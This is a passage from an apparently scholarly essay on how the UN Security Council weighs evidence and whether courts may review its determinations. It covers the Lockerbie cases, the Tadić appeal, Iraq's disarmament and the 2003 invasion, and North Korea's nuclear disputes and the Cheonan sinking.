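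Schwebel's most practical objection was that the Council cannot be a party to a case before the Court. The Court would be judging the Council's decision without hearing from the Council, and its judgment would bind only the states in the case. This is a serious difficulty if the complaint concerns facts, because a member may believe an accusation based on intelligence that only it has seen. It was less serious in the Lockerbie cases, because Libya was suing the governments that had supplied the accusation.

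### Britain's case against review

In March 1999, shortly before the suspects reached the Netherlands, the United Kingdom filed its written defence on the merits. It accepted that the Court might need to check whether the Council had followed the correct procedure and obtained the necessary votes. But it argued that the Court could not ask whether a threat existed, whether the Council had chosen suitable measures, or whether Libya had complied with them, because those decisions belonged to the Council alone.

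The concession on procedure did little to weaken Britain's case. Libya repeated its objection that the three accusing governments should have abstained on resolution 731, and argued that this made both that resolution and resolution 748 invalid. Britain replied that the duty to abstain did not arise because the Council had been dealing with a "situation" rather than a "dispute", and that the Council itself decides which it is dealing with. It added that resolution 731 was unanimous and would have passed even if the three governments had abstained.

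Britain supported this with an episode from 1951, when the Council was considering Egypt's restrictions on the Suez Canal. Egypt argued that five members had protested about the restrictions and were therefore parties who had to abstain, which would have left six of the eleven members to vote, one fewer than the Council then needed to pass anything. The Council did not accept the argument, and the five voted. A court that accepts the Council's own label in this way cannot stop a government from judging its own case, though it can still check that the votes were counted correctly.

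Libya also argued that Lockerbie was unlike the crises in Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Iraq, where either the threat was real or the evidence raised no problem. Britain replied that the evidence was irrelevant, because nobody had asked the Council or the Court to rule on the charges against the two men. Britain was right, because the Council had found a threat in Libya's failure to respond, not in the bombing. That wording meant the Council did not have to judge the evidence, and it would also keep the evidence out of any court's review of the determination.

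There are two other good reasons to leave the finding of a threat to the Council. The first is that the Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so a judge who thinks the Council has exaggerated a danger has no legal rule for how much danger is enough. The second is that the finding needs to be final. In 1966 the Council found a threat to the peace in Southern Rhodesia, where a white-minority government had declared independence from Britain, and went on to impose the UN's first mandatory economic sanctions. Critics objected that the matter was internal and that Rhodesia had attacked nobody. Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique, questioned the legality of the Council's first resolution under Chapter VII that year. If a court could have reopened the finding, every government that wanted to keep trading with Rhodesia would have had an excuse to wait for the judgment.

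The argument that courts have no yardstick for a "threat" works for borderline cases but not for extreme ones. A judge does not need a definition of the term to see that a finding is flawed if none of the members who voted for it believed it.

### Pretext

Libya called the determination a pretext. To support that accusation, it had to show that the Council had found a threat in order to get around the Montreal Convention, not that the Council had overestimated the danger. In a 1971 dissent that Bedjaoui quoted, the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice had already written that the Council may act to preserve peace provided that the threat is not "a mere figment or pretext". He worried that governments could present almost any bitter international quarrel as a latent threat.

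The accusation of bad faith is hard to sustain on the Lockerbie facts. The Council first took up the matter in January 1992, six weeks before Libya sued, and the two airliner bombings had killed 440 people. The timing of resolution 748 suggests that its sponsors wanted to act before the Court did, but they could also have sincerely believed that Libya was dangerous. It is also unclear how many of the ten governments that voted for the resolution must have acted in bad faith for a court to find that the Council itself had.

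The American lawyer Thomas Franck believed that the Court had already claimed the power to hear such accusations. *The "Powers of Appreciation"* (Franck, 1992) compares the order of April 1992 with *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). In that case the US Supreme Court refused to give William Marbury the government post he was suing for, which suited President Jefferson, but the same judgment established that the courts decide whether the other branches have obeyed the Constitution. The Constitution does not expressly give the courts that role, just as the Charter does not expressly give it to the International Court.

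Franck thought the Court had three choices in 1992. It could suspend the sanctions until it had heard the full case, refuse because Libya had not yet shown that the Council had exceeded its powers, or declare that it could never question a Chapter VII decision. To make either of the first two choices, the Court would have to assume that it may review the Council. Franck thought the majority had taken the second, "if rather softly".

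The Court expressly declined to settle the resolution's legal effect, and it did not examine whether the Council had acted in bad faith. It presumed that the resolution was valid without ruling on Libya's objections. Comparing the order to *Marbury* therefore reads too much into it, since the Supreme Court struck down part of an Act of Congress in that case and the International Court did nothing comparable.

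The 1998 judgment supports Franck's view better than the order he was writing about. The Court could have held that the resolutions ended the case, as Schwebel wanted, but it let the case continue. It might still have concluded at the final stage that the resolutions left Libya with nothing to claim.

### The Tadić appeal

The Yugoslavia tribunal had already gone further when Duško Tadić challenged its creation. The trial judges said they could not question the resolution that had created the tribunal, but on 2 October 1995 the appeals chamber decided, by four votes to one, that it could. It reasoned that every court must be able to determine whether it has jurisdiction, and that the tribunal would have none if the resolution was void.

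The appeals judges then tested the Council's determination against the Charter's Purposes and Principles. The wider the Council's discretion, they said, the less a court can review, although it keeps some power to do so, particularly where the Council might have manifestly contradicted those Purposes and Principles. The determination on Yugoslavia easily met this test because a war was going on, and even a purely civil war counts as a threat to the peace under the Council's settled practice. All five judges rejected Tadić's challenge.

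*Tadić* is the best precedent for review, but a limited one. By the time of the appeal, Tadić no longer denied that there had been a threat. He objected to the Council's choice of a criminal court as the remedy, so the judges did not have to resolve any dispute about the facts. They were also examining the basis of their own authority. The International Court exists under the Charter, so it would not have that reason to examine a sanctions resolution.

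The decision weakens Schwebel's argument in one respect, because it shows that a court with no general power to review the Council may still have to examine a resolution to decide the case before it. Libya's case would have raised the validity of resolution 748 in a similarly indirect way.

### Faults a court might catch

The International Court never decided whether it could overturn the determination. On 9 September 2003 the parties told it they had agreed to drop both cases permanently. It removed them from its list the next day, two days before the Council lifted the sanctions. Any prediction about a future challenge must therefore rest on *Tadić*, the judges' separate opinions and what governments have conceded.

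A court would most easily find a procedural fault. In 1971 the International Court ruled on South Africa's objection that abstentions had made a resolution invalid, and Britain cited that ruling in 1999 when it accepted that the Court might have to check the Council's votes. If the Council's president wrongly declared a draft adopted with eight votes, or despite a veto, a court could rule that the resolution was not binding.

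A court might also refuse to apply a resolution that broke one of the basic norms known as *jus cogens*. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had appointed as a judge in its genocide case, suggested that the Council's arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia might lose its force if it made UN members assist in genocide. Writing only for himself, he reasoned that Article 103 places Council decisions above treaties but not above *jus cogens*. European courts have since protected some people on UN sanctions lists by reviewing the European laws that carry out the sanctions, which leaves the Council's own finding in place.

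A state might be able to challenge a determination on the ground of bad faith, but it could seldom prove it. It might succeed with documents showing that the members had known an accusation was false. But if one government had fabricated the evidence and deceived the other fourteen, most of the votes would have been honest, and a court that looked for bad faith in the Council as a whole might not find it.

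Weak evidence for the determination would probably not be enough for a court to overturn it. The Charter sets no standard of proof, so the Council breaks no rule by acting on a thin case, and it can avoid the issue by basing its finding on a refusal to cooperate or a future risk. The presumption of validity would also leave the accused state to prove its objection, possibly without seeing the intelligence against it. A claim with no factual basis at all might qualify as Fitzmaurice's "figment", but an innocent state whose accusers had made an honest mistake would have much less chance of success. It might also have to wait years for a ruling. Libya had been under sanctions for nearly six years when the Court decided that it could hear the case.

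## Iraq: placing the burden of proof on the suspected state

Iraq had to satisfy the Council that it no longer possessed certain weapons. This was much harder to show than compliance with the main demand on Libya, which was to hand over two suspects. The sanctions on Iraq stayed in place as long as it could not account for some of the weapons. In 2003 the United States and Britain also treated the gaps in Iraq's account as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and they invaded. Their own investigators then concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

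### The terms of the ceasefire

The Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April by twelve votes to one (Cuba), with Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material or equipment for making nuclear weapons.

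Iraq had fifteen days to declare which prohibited items it held and where. A new body of inspectors, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the chemical, biological and missile sites, including any that Iraq had not declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would do the same for the nuclear programme. The inspectors would then remove or destroy the prohibited items, or supervise Iraq as it destroyed them.

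Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, states could buy Iraqi oil and other goods again once the Council had approved a fund for the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions" required for disarmament. The Council did not specify how much evidence it would need. If the inspectors could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed a weapon, the members could not agree that the work was complete, and the sanctions continued. Doubt therefore counted against Iraq, although it would help the accused in a criminal trial. Any permanent member could also veto an end to the sanctions, as with Libya.

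### A record of concealment

Iraq soon gave the Council good reason to distrust it. It kept chemical weapons and made false declarations about them, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). The United States set up the Survey Group after the invasion to search for the weapons, with British and Australian help.

Iraq also left most of its nuclear programme out of its first declaration. At the end of May 1991 Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the programme, ordered officials to collect any documents and equipment that would reveal it, and they hid these in various places. Iraq admitted that it had a large uranium enrichment programme only after IAEA inspectors seized some of the equipment that summer. The Iraq Survey Group found that the programme had employed several thousand people. After invading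 Kuwait, Iraq had planned to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

These discoveries shook American intelligence analysts. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they concluded that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by President George W. Bush's commission on the later intelligence failure. Iraq also did not admit to having had biological weapons until 1995, after four years of inspections, so it was reasonable not to take its word.

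Despite this, the inspectors supervised the destruction of large quantities of chemical weapons, demolished a biological weapons plant and removed Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material. But they could not verify Iraq's claim that it had destroyed everything else (Congressional Research Service, 2004). They left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

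### Resolution 1441

Under American pressure, Iraq agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) contains the resolution's text and the members' statements.

In the preamble, the Council recognised the threat to international peace posed by Iraq's "non-compliance with Council resolutions" and its "proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles". The inspectors had seen the non-compliance themselves. The proliferation claim is vaguer, because the Council did not say whether it meant Iraq's past weapons or weapons it still had.

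The Council then decided, in paragraph 1, that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end the treaty. The Council based this finding mainly on Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors and to complete its disarmament, so it did not need to show that Iraq had any prohibited weapons.

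Paragraph 2 gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Under paragraph 3, it had thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes and its civilian chemical, biological and nuclear work. The Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said the sponsors had clarified that Iraq could take longer over the civilian part.

Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully" in carrying out the resolution would be a further material breach, which the Council would then assess. The "and" most naturally means that both conditions had to be met. But in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion dated 7 December, the US Justice Department advised the vice president's lawyer that false statements or omissions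 would be enough "by themselves". One can defend this reading on the ground that a false declaration is also a failure to comply with paragraph 3, but it makes the second condition almost redundant.

If Iraq had no weapons, the truthful answer in its declaration would be "none", but a government convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons would count that answer as a false statement. Iraq could avoid this only by supplying enough evidence to change that government's mind.

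### Three accounts in early 2003

The inspectors returned in late November under a new name, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. On 27 January 2003, Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council that Iraq had opened every site the inspectors had asked to see, all but one of them promptly. It had not been nearly as helpful with evidence. Its declaration ran to some 12,000 pages, but most of them reprinted older documents and did not seem to settle any of the open questions. Blix gave several examples:

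- Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document gave a figure of 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.
- Iraq said it had destroyed all its anthrax in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of this. It had also left out a table of imported material for growing bacteria and renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate.
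- There were signs that Iraq had made more progress with VX, a nerve agent, than it admitted.
- Two new types of missile had flown 183 and 161 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit.

The inspectors could examine the missiles, which were likely violations. The other examples mostly concerned things Iraq could not account for, and Blix did not claim that the weapons still existed. Iraqi officials had told him they should be presumed innocent. He replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had prohibited weapons nor that it had none, because "presumptions do not solve the problem".

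The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, was much more certain when he addressed the Council on 5 February. He argued that the Council had "placed the burden on Iraq to comply and disarm" (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and quoted unnamed defectors. He described his claims as "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence".

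Powell's passage on chemical weapons shows how a burden of proof can turn into a claim of fact. He listed the weapons Iraq had not accounted for, including the 6,500 bombs, and said accurately that the United States had evidence they had existed but none from Iraq that it had destroyed them. He later gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq now had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. He offered intercepts and photographs in support, but they did not show the size of a stockpile, which could not be inferred from missing paperwork.

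Other members had no good way to check what Powell told them. They could not question the defectors he cited, and he said he could not tell them everything the United States knew. According to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003), several members wanted to give the inspectors more time, and France suggested doubling or tripling their number. Iraq's ambassador replied at the same meeting, and two weeks later Iraq asked the UN to circulate a written answer from its foreign minister (Aldouri and Sabri, *Letter dated 19 February 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 2003).

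The inspectors could test some of the intelligence because resolution 1441 asked governments to share what they knew with them. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported on documents from several states that appeared to record a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. President Bush had told Congress in January that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, though Powell left the claim out of his speech. IAEA experts compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from the government of Niger and concluded that the documents were "not authentic", according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

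ElBaradei also answered one of Powell's best arguments. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it said were for rockets. Powell suspected that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because Iraq required more precise manufacturing than the United States did for similar rockets and kept tightening the specifications. The IAEA found that Iraqi engineers had taken the original measurements from imported rockets before 1987, and that several committees had later changed the specifications while trying to rescue a struggling project. Twelve days before the war began, ElBaradei reported that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

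### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Survey Group had about 1,600 people, including support staff, and worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Duelfer led it from January 2004, and his *Finding the Truth* describes how the group searched suspected sites, sorted through captured documents and interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. An FBI agent spent several hours a day for months talking to Saddam. The group's main findings appear below beside the earlier claims.

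| Subject | What the Council heard in early 2003 | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Powell: Iraq has 100 to 500 tons of agent. Blix: Iraq has not accounted for 6,500 bombs. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. A few old, abandoned munitions remained, and there were no credible signs of later production. |
| Musayyib depot | Powell: a photograph and a human source show Iraq moving chemical weapons there in May 2002. | No chemical weapons activity. |
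| Biological weapons | Powell: Iraq has them, and at least seven mobile factories. Blix: anthrax might still exist. | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile factories. |
| Nuclear weapons | Powell: Iraq never abandoned the programme and wants tubes for centrifuges. IAEA: no evidence of a revival, and the tubes were probably for rockets. | Saddam ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. The tubes were best explained as rocket parts. |
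| Scud-type missiles | Powell: Iraq has up to a few dozen. Blix: significant questions remain. | No evidence that Iraq kept any after 1991. |
| Shorter-range missiles | Powell and Blix: two types have exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. | Iraq had deployed missiles that exceeded the limit. |

Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that the group also found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The IAEA's conclusions therefore held up well. Blix's did too, because he had mostly described what he did not know.

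Iraq had not been fully honest even in 2002. It never declared the secret laboratories where its intelligence service had tested poisons. Saddam hoped to resume making chemical weapons once the sanctions ended, and Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. The Council was therefore right that Iraq had failed to comply. If its reference to proliferation meant that Iraq still had stockpiles, the Council was wrong about that.

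Powell's claim about mobile factories relied on unreliable sources. He told the Council that an eyewitness, a chemical engineer, had described the factories and that three other sources supported his account. The commission's *Case Study* concluded that almost all the American information on these factories had come from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before the speech, but nobody told Powell. The speech also used information from another source whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier.

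According to the commission, analysts had "shifted the burden of proof" by demanding evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, and under that reasoning no amount of cooperation could disprove their theory. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had shown inspectors in 1996, yet analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story.

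The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. If it was right, Powell misled the Council without meaning to, and a rule against bad faith would not have stopped him.

### Proving that nothing is left

In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed its hidden chemical weapons without telling the inspectors. If it had done this under their supervision, as resolution 687 required, they would have counted the bombs and recorded the result. Instead, Iraq later had to prove how many weapons it had made, used and destroyed. Iraqi officials told Blix that they had destroyed all the documents on the biological programme along with the weapons.

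Without records, the remaining evidence is weak. Inspectors can confirm that one warehouse is empty, but the weapons might be in another. Scientists can testify that the weapons are gone, but the government may have threatened them. According to the Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy the weapons, which means many officials could not have given reliable testimony even if they had wanted to. Errors in old paperwork can also make weapons appear to be missing when they never existed. The missing 6,500 bombs were the difference between two Iraqi figures for an eight-year war, and either figure may have been wrong.

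The tubes show how much records matter. Iraq had kept design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings for the rocket project, so the IAEA could reach a firm conclusion within about three months. For the weapons Iraq had destroyed in secret, the Survey Group needed more than a year, control of the country and access to its captured leaders. Even then it could not examine all of Iraq's huge stock of conventional munitions, so its conclusion was still a judgment, though a well-supported one.

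### Whether the burden was fair

There is a good case for putting the burden on Iraq. It controlled the sites, archives and scientists, while inspectors knew only what they could find. If inspectors had to prove that weapons existed, a government could escape sanctions by hiding them well. Iraq had also made its disarmament harder to prove by destroying weapons without the required supervision. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and welcomed inspectors to confirm it.

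Saddam told American interrogators that he had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, according to a summary in the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). A state that wants its enemies to believe it is armed has little ground to object if the Council also believes it.

These arguments justify continuing inspections and restrictions while the question is open, but they do not make it more likely that any particular weapon exists. Similarly, a tax office may refuse a deduction because a taxpayer has lost her receipts, but this does not show that she never spent the money. Iraq's past concealment was some evidence that it was hiding weapons again, but far too little to justify Powell's certainty.

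The burden of proof is also harder to defend when a government's failure to meet it harms other people. Blix told the Council that the sanctions had taken "a severe toll" before a programme allowing Iraq to sell oil for food eased their effects. Ordinary Iraqis suffered from the shortages and had no power to produce the missing records.

The Council had tried to make the test easier to pass. In resolution 1284 of December 1999, it offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated with inspectors for a set period and made progress on the most important open questions. Iraq would not have had to account for every weapon first. This was a sensible way to deal with lost records, but Iraq refused to admit the inspectors.

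### The Council and the invasion

The Council never voted on Powell's evidence. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution. The draft, which CBS News published, stated that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully, so it alleged both conditions in paragraph 4. France threatened to veto it, and the sponsors lacked the nine votes they needed. They abandoned the draft on 17 March without a vote. Blix (2003) recorded in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the UN withdrew its inspectors the next day and that the invasion began on 19 March.

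The United States and Britain argued that they already had the Council's permission to use force. Resolution 678 of November 1990 had authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In their view, the ceasefire had only suspended that authority, and Iraq's material breach revived it. Resolution 1441 recalled the 1990 authorisation in its preamble, and paragraph 12 required the Council to meet and "consider the situation" after a further breach. The resolution did not expressly require another decision before states could use force.

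Opponents replied that the 1990 authorisation was for the war over Kuwait, and that resolution 687 left any "further steps" to the Council as a whole. They could also cite the American ambassador, John Negroponte, who said when the Council adopted resolution 1441 that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. His British colleague said that the matter would return to the Council for discussion if there was a further breach, and Mexico said that force required the Council's prior and explicit authorisation. But Negroponte also said that, if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing the Council's earlier decisions. Most international lawyers who have written about the invasion reject the American and British argument, though no international court has ruled on it.

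On 22 May 2003 the Council lifted the trade sanctions but kept the arms embargo. It had never agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

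## North Korea: from unverified declarations to nuclear tests

Like Iraq, North Korea gave inspectors a declaration of its nuclear material that left out things they could detect. The Council kept Iraq under sanctions while gaps in its declarations remained, but in 1993 it only asked North Korea to cooperate. It did not impose sanctions on North Korea until October 2006, five days after the country announced a nuclear test.

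### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement, which allows the IAEA to check that promise, took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material and sites, including a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon. It said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to extract a little plutonium from damaged reactor fuel.

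Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel and leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) in the plutonium and waste depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Some isotopes also decay at known rates, so a laboratory can estimate when the plant separated the plutonium. If the plant had run only once, its plutonium and waste should have matched.

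In April 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the plutonium and waste samples from North Korea did not match (IAEA, 1993). The waste indicated that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium indicated that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the samples to two gloves from different pairs, whose partners had to be somewhere. The analyses also suggested that the reprocessing plant had run several times.

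The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams might be an unreported experiment, while several kilograms would be enough for a bomb. A few kilograms of plutonium are easy to hide because they are no bigger than a fist. But producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the inspectors looked for the waste.

Satellite images suggested two sites for inspectors to examine. In September 1992, two IAEA officials had visited a building at Yongbyon that appeared to have one storey and contained military equipment. Satellite images taken during its construction showed a lower floor, apparently designed for nuclear waste, which landscaping had since hidden. Other images showed a second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. According to a United Nations account, the images came from the United States.

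North Korea insisted that both sites were military and objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. The objection was weak, because the IAEA's own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. The inspectors used the third party's pictures only to decide where to seek more samples, and those samples could have shown the suspicion to be wrong.

North Korea also had an innocent explanation. In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated for the 1995 NPT conference, it blamed a calculation error by the IAEA and said that solution from an early plutonium experiment had gone into the waste tank. Mixing waste from different sources could confuse the analysis. Samples from the two sites might have helped settle the matter, but North Korea refused to allow them.

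### What the IAEA Board reported

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, something the IAEA had never done at an undeclared location. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, reported North Korea to the Council on 1 April. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the findings that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement by denying access and that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that the country had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board did not find that any diversion had taken place.

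Article 19 of North Korea's safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA Board of Governors to go to the Security Council if the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. North Korea had therefore agreed in advance that unresolved doubt would be enough for a referral. This rule is sensible because it lets inspectors report their doubts without claiming to know more than they do.

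The Board had adopted its two previous resolutions on North Korea without a vote, but China and Libya voted against this one.

### Resolution 825

The Council adopted resolution 825 on 11 May 1993 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT and to comply with its safeguards agreement. The Council promised to consider further action if necessary, but it imposed no sanctions and did not determine that there was a threat to the peace.

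The Council could have found a threat to the peace without deciding how much plutonium North Korea had, so weak evidence does not explain its restraint. A year earlier, it had based such a finding on Libya's refusal to meet its demands, and North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors was just as clear.

China wanted North Korea to settle the matter in talks with the IAEA, the United States and South Korea, and could have vetoed anything stronger. Other members also had a reason to hold back, because North Korea's withdrawal would take effect only after three months' notice and sanctions might have driven it out of the treaty. In June, after opening talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal just before the notice ran out.

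The delay gave North Korea time to unload the reactor's fuel in the spring of 1994 without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's operating history. The United States began to seek sanctions, but a visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement postponed a full accounting of the plutonium already produced, and the IAEA never completed it.

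North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed the fuel unloaded in 1994. That fuel would have given it plenty of plutonium, so its later bombs do not prove that its 1992 declaration was false.

### The second referral

The Agreed Framework collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed that only one day of its notice period remained, because it had suspended its first withdrawal a day before it took effect. The IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Council for a second time on 12 February.

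The Council took eight weeks to meet on the referral and then adopted nothing. According to RFE/RL (2003), American officials wanted a statement condemning North Korea, but China and Russia feared it would escalate the crisis. After closed talks on 9 April, the Council's president told reporters that members were concerned. The next day, by the usual count of its notice period, North Korea became the first state to leave the NPT.

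The case for a finding was stronger than in 1993, since North Korea had openly expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, yet the Council did less. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, mention two other reasons for caution: the invasion of Iraq had just divided the Council, and North Korea had threatened to treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

### The nuclear test of 2006

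In July 2006 North Korea test-fired several ballistic missiles. The Council unanimously condemned the launches in resolution 1695, without citing Chapter VII. On 3 October North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. The Council urged it not to in a presidential statement on 6 October (United Nations, *In Presidential Statement, Security Council Urges Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*, 2006). Three days later North Korea said it had carried out the test.

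*2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, published by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), reports that more than twenty seismic stations in the CTBTO's monitoring network recorded the event. Governments received the first automatic analysis within two hours and a detailed one on 11 October. Seismic records can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they cannot by themselves show that a small explosion was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive particles or gases that have escaped into the air.

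The Council voted without confirmation that North Korea had conducted a nuclear test. The Sun Journal reported that on 13 October American air samples were giving contradictory results, and Chinese and Japanese officials said their own sampling had found no radioactive traces. The Council nevertheless adopted resolution 1718 unanimously the next day. In the preamble it expressed concern at North Korea's "claim" to have conducted a test and determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security".

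Evidence of a nuclear test followed within weeks. On 16 October the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced that samples collected on 11 October had confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. Two weeks after the test, a station in northern Canada detected a raised level of xenon-133, a radioactive gas, consistent with a release from North Korea.

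The Council had effectively relied on North Korea's own announcement of a nuclear test, and North Korea had an obvious motive to exaggerate its power. Even if the test had been faked, the determination would not necessarily have been wrong. Japan's ambassador argued that a "claim of nuclear capability" by a reckless government with ballistic missiles was itself a grave threat, according to the United Nations (2006) record of the meeting. North Korea's ambassador did not deny the test. He called the resolution "gangster-like" and accused the Council of ignoring the American nuclear threat.

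Acting under Article 41, the Council banned the supply of major conventional arms, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods to North Korea. It also froze the assets of people and organisations connected with the weapons programmes and barred those people from travelling.

### How much depended on China

China's vote is hard to explain by the strength of the proof, because its own air samples had found nothing. North Korea had defied a public warning that China had joined, and had boasted about it. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the Council that North Korea had "flagrantly" conducted the test. Because North Korea had announced the test itself, China could not protect its neighbour by disputing the facts.

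China still limited the response. It opposed the use of force, and the Council took only measures under Article 41. The resolution called on states to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea. According to The Washington Times (2006), Wang said after the vote that China would not do so, and he welcomed what he called a "watered-down" text.

The three episodes suggest that China's position mattered more than the quality of the evidence. In 1993 and 2003 the Council had solid proof of a refusal, but China opposed sanctions. In 2006 China supported sanctions even though laboratory confirmation was still missing. Evidence and politics were still partly connected, because the test changed China's position. A better analysis of the 1992 samples probably would not have done so.

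### The sinking of the Cheonan

On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* broke apart and sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. North Korea denied involvement, so the Council had to decide whether to accept other governments' evidence about who was responsible.

South Korea formed an investigation group of 50 South Koreans and 24 foreign experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. On 20 May it published its conclusions in the Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS “Cheonan”* (2010). Its case had three steps:

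- **An explosion under the ship.** The keel had bent sharply upwards, wires had snapped without signs of heat, and the dead had fractures but no burns. Eleven stations had detected low-frequency sound waves from a blast. Simulations suggested 200 to 300 kilograms of explosive, 6 to 9 metres down.
- **A North Korean torpedo.** A vessel dredging the seabed had recovered propellers, a motor and a steering section. They matched drawings in a North Korean export brochure, and a Korean marking meaning "No. 1" resembled the marking on a torpedo that South Korea already had.
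- **A North Korean submarine.** A few small submarines had left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it. Submarines from neighbouring countries had been in or near their home bases.

The first step has the most physical evidence. The second depends on trusting South Korea about where it found the parts. The investigators did not report that anyone had seen or tracked the submarine that fired, so for the third step they relied partly on classified intelligence and on ruling out other suspects. North Korea is still the most likely culprit, but outsiders could not check all the evidence. The article *Rush to Judgment* pointed to inconsistencies in the report and called for a new team to restart the investigation.

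A second inquiry came from the United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the southern side of the Korean armistice. The American ambassador sent its report to the Council with *Letter dated 23 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (Rice, 2010). Unusually, the investigators stated their standard of proof, which was "clear and convincing" evidence that leaves no serious or substantial doubt. They concluded that the case against North Korea met the higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

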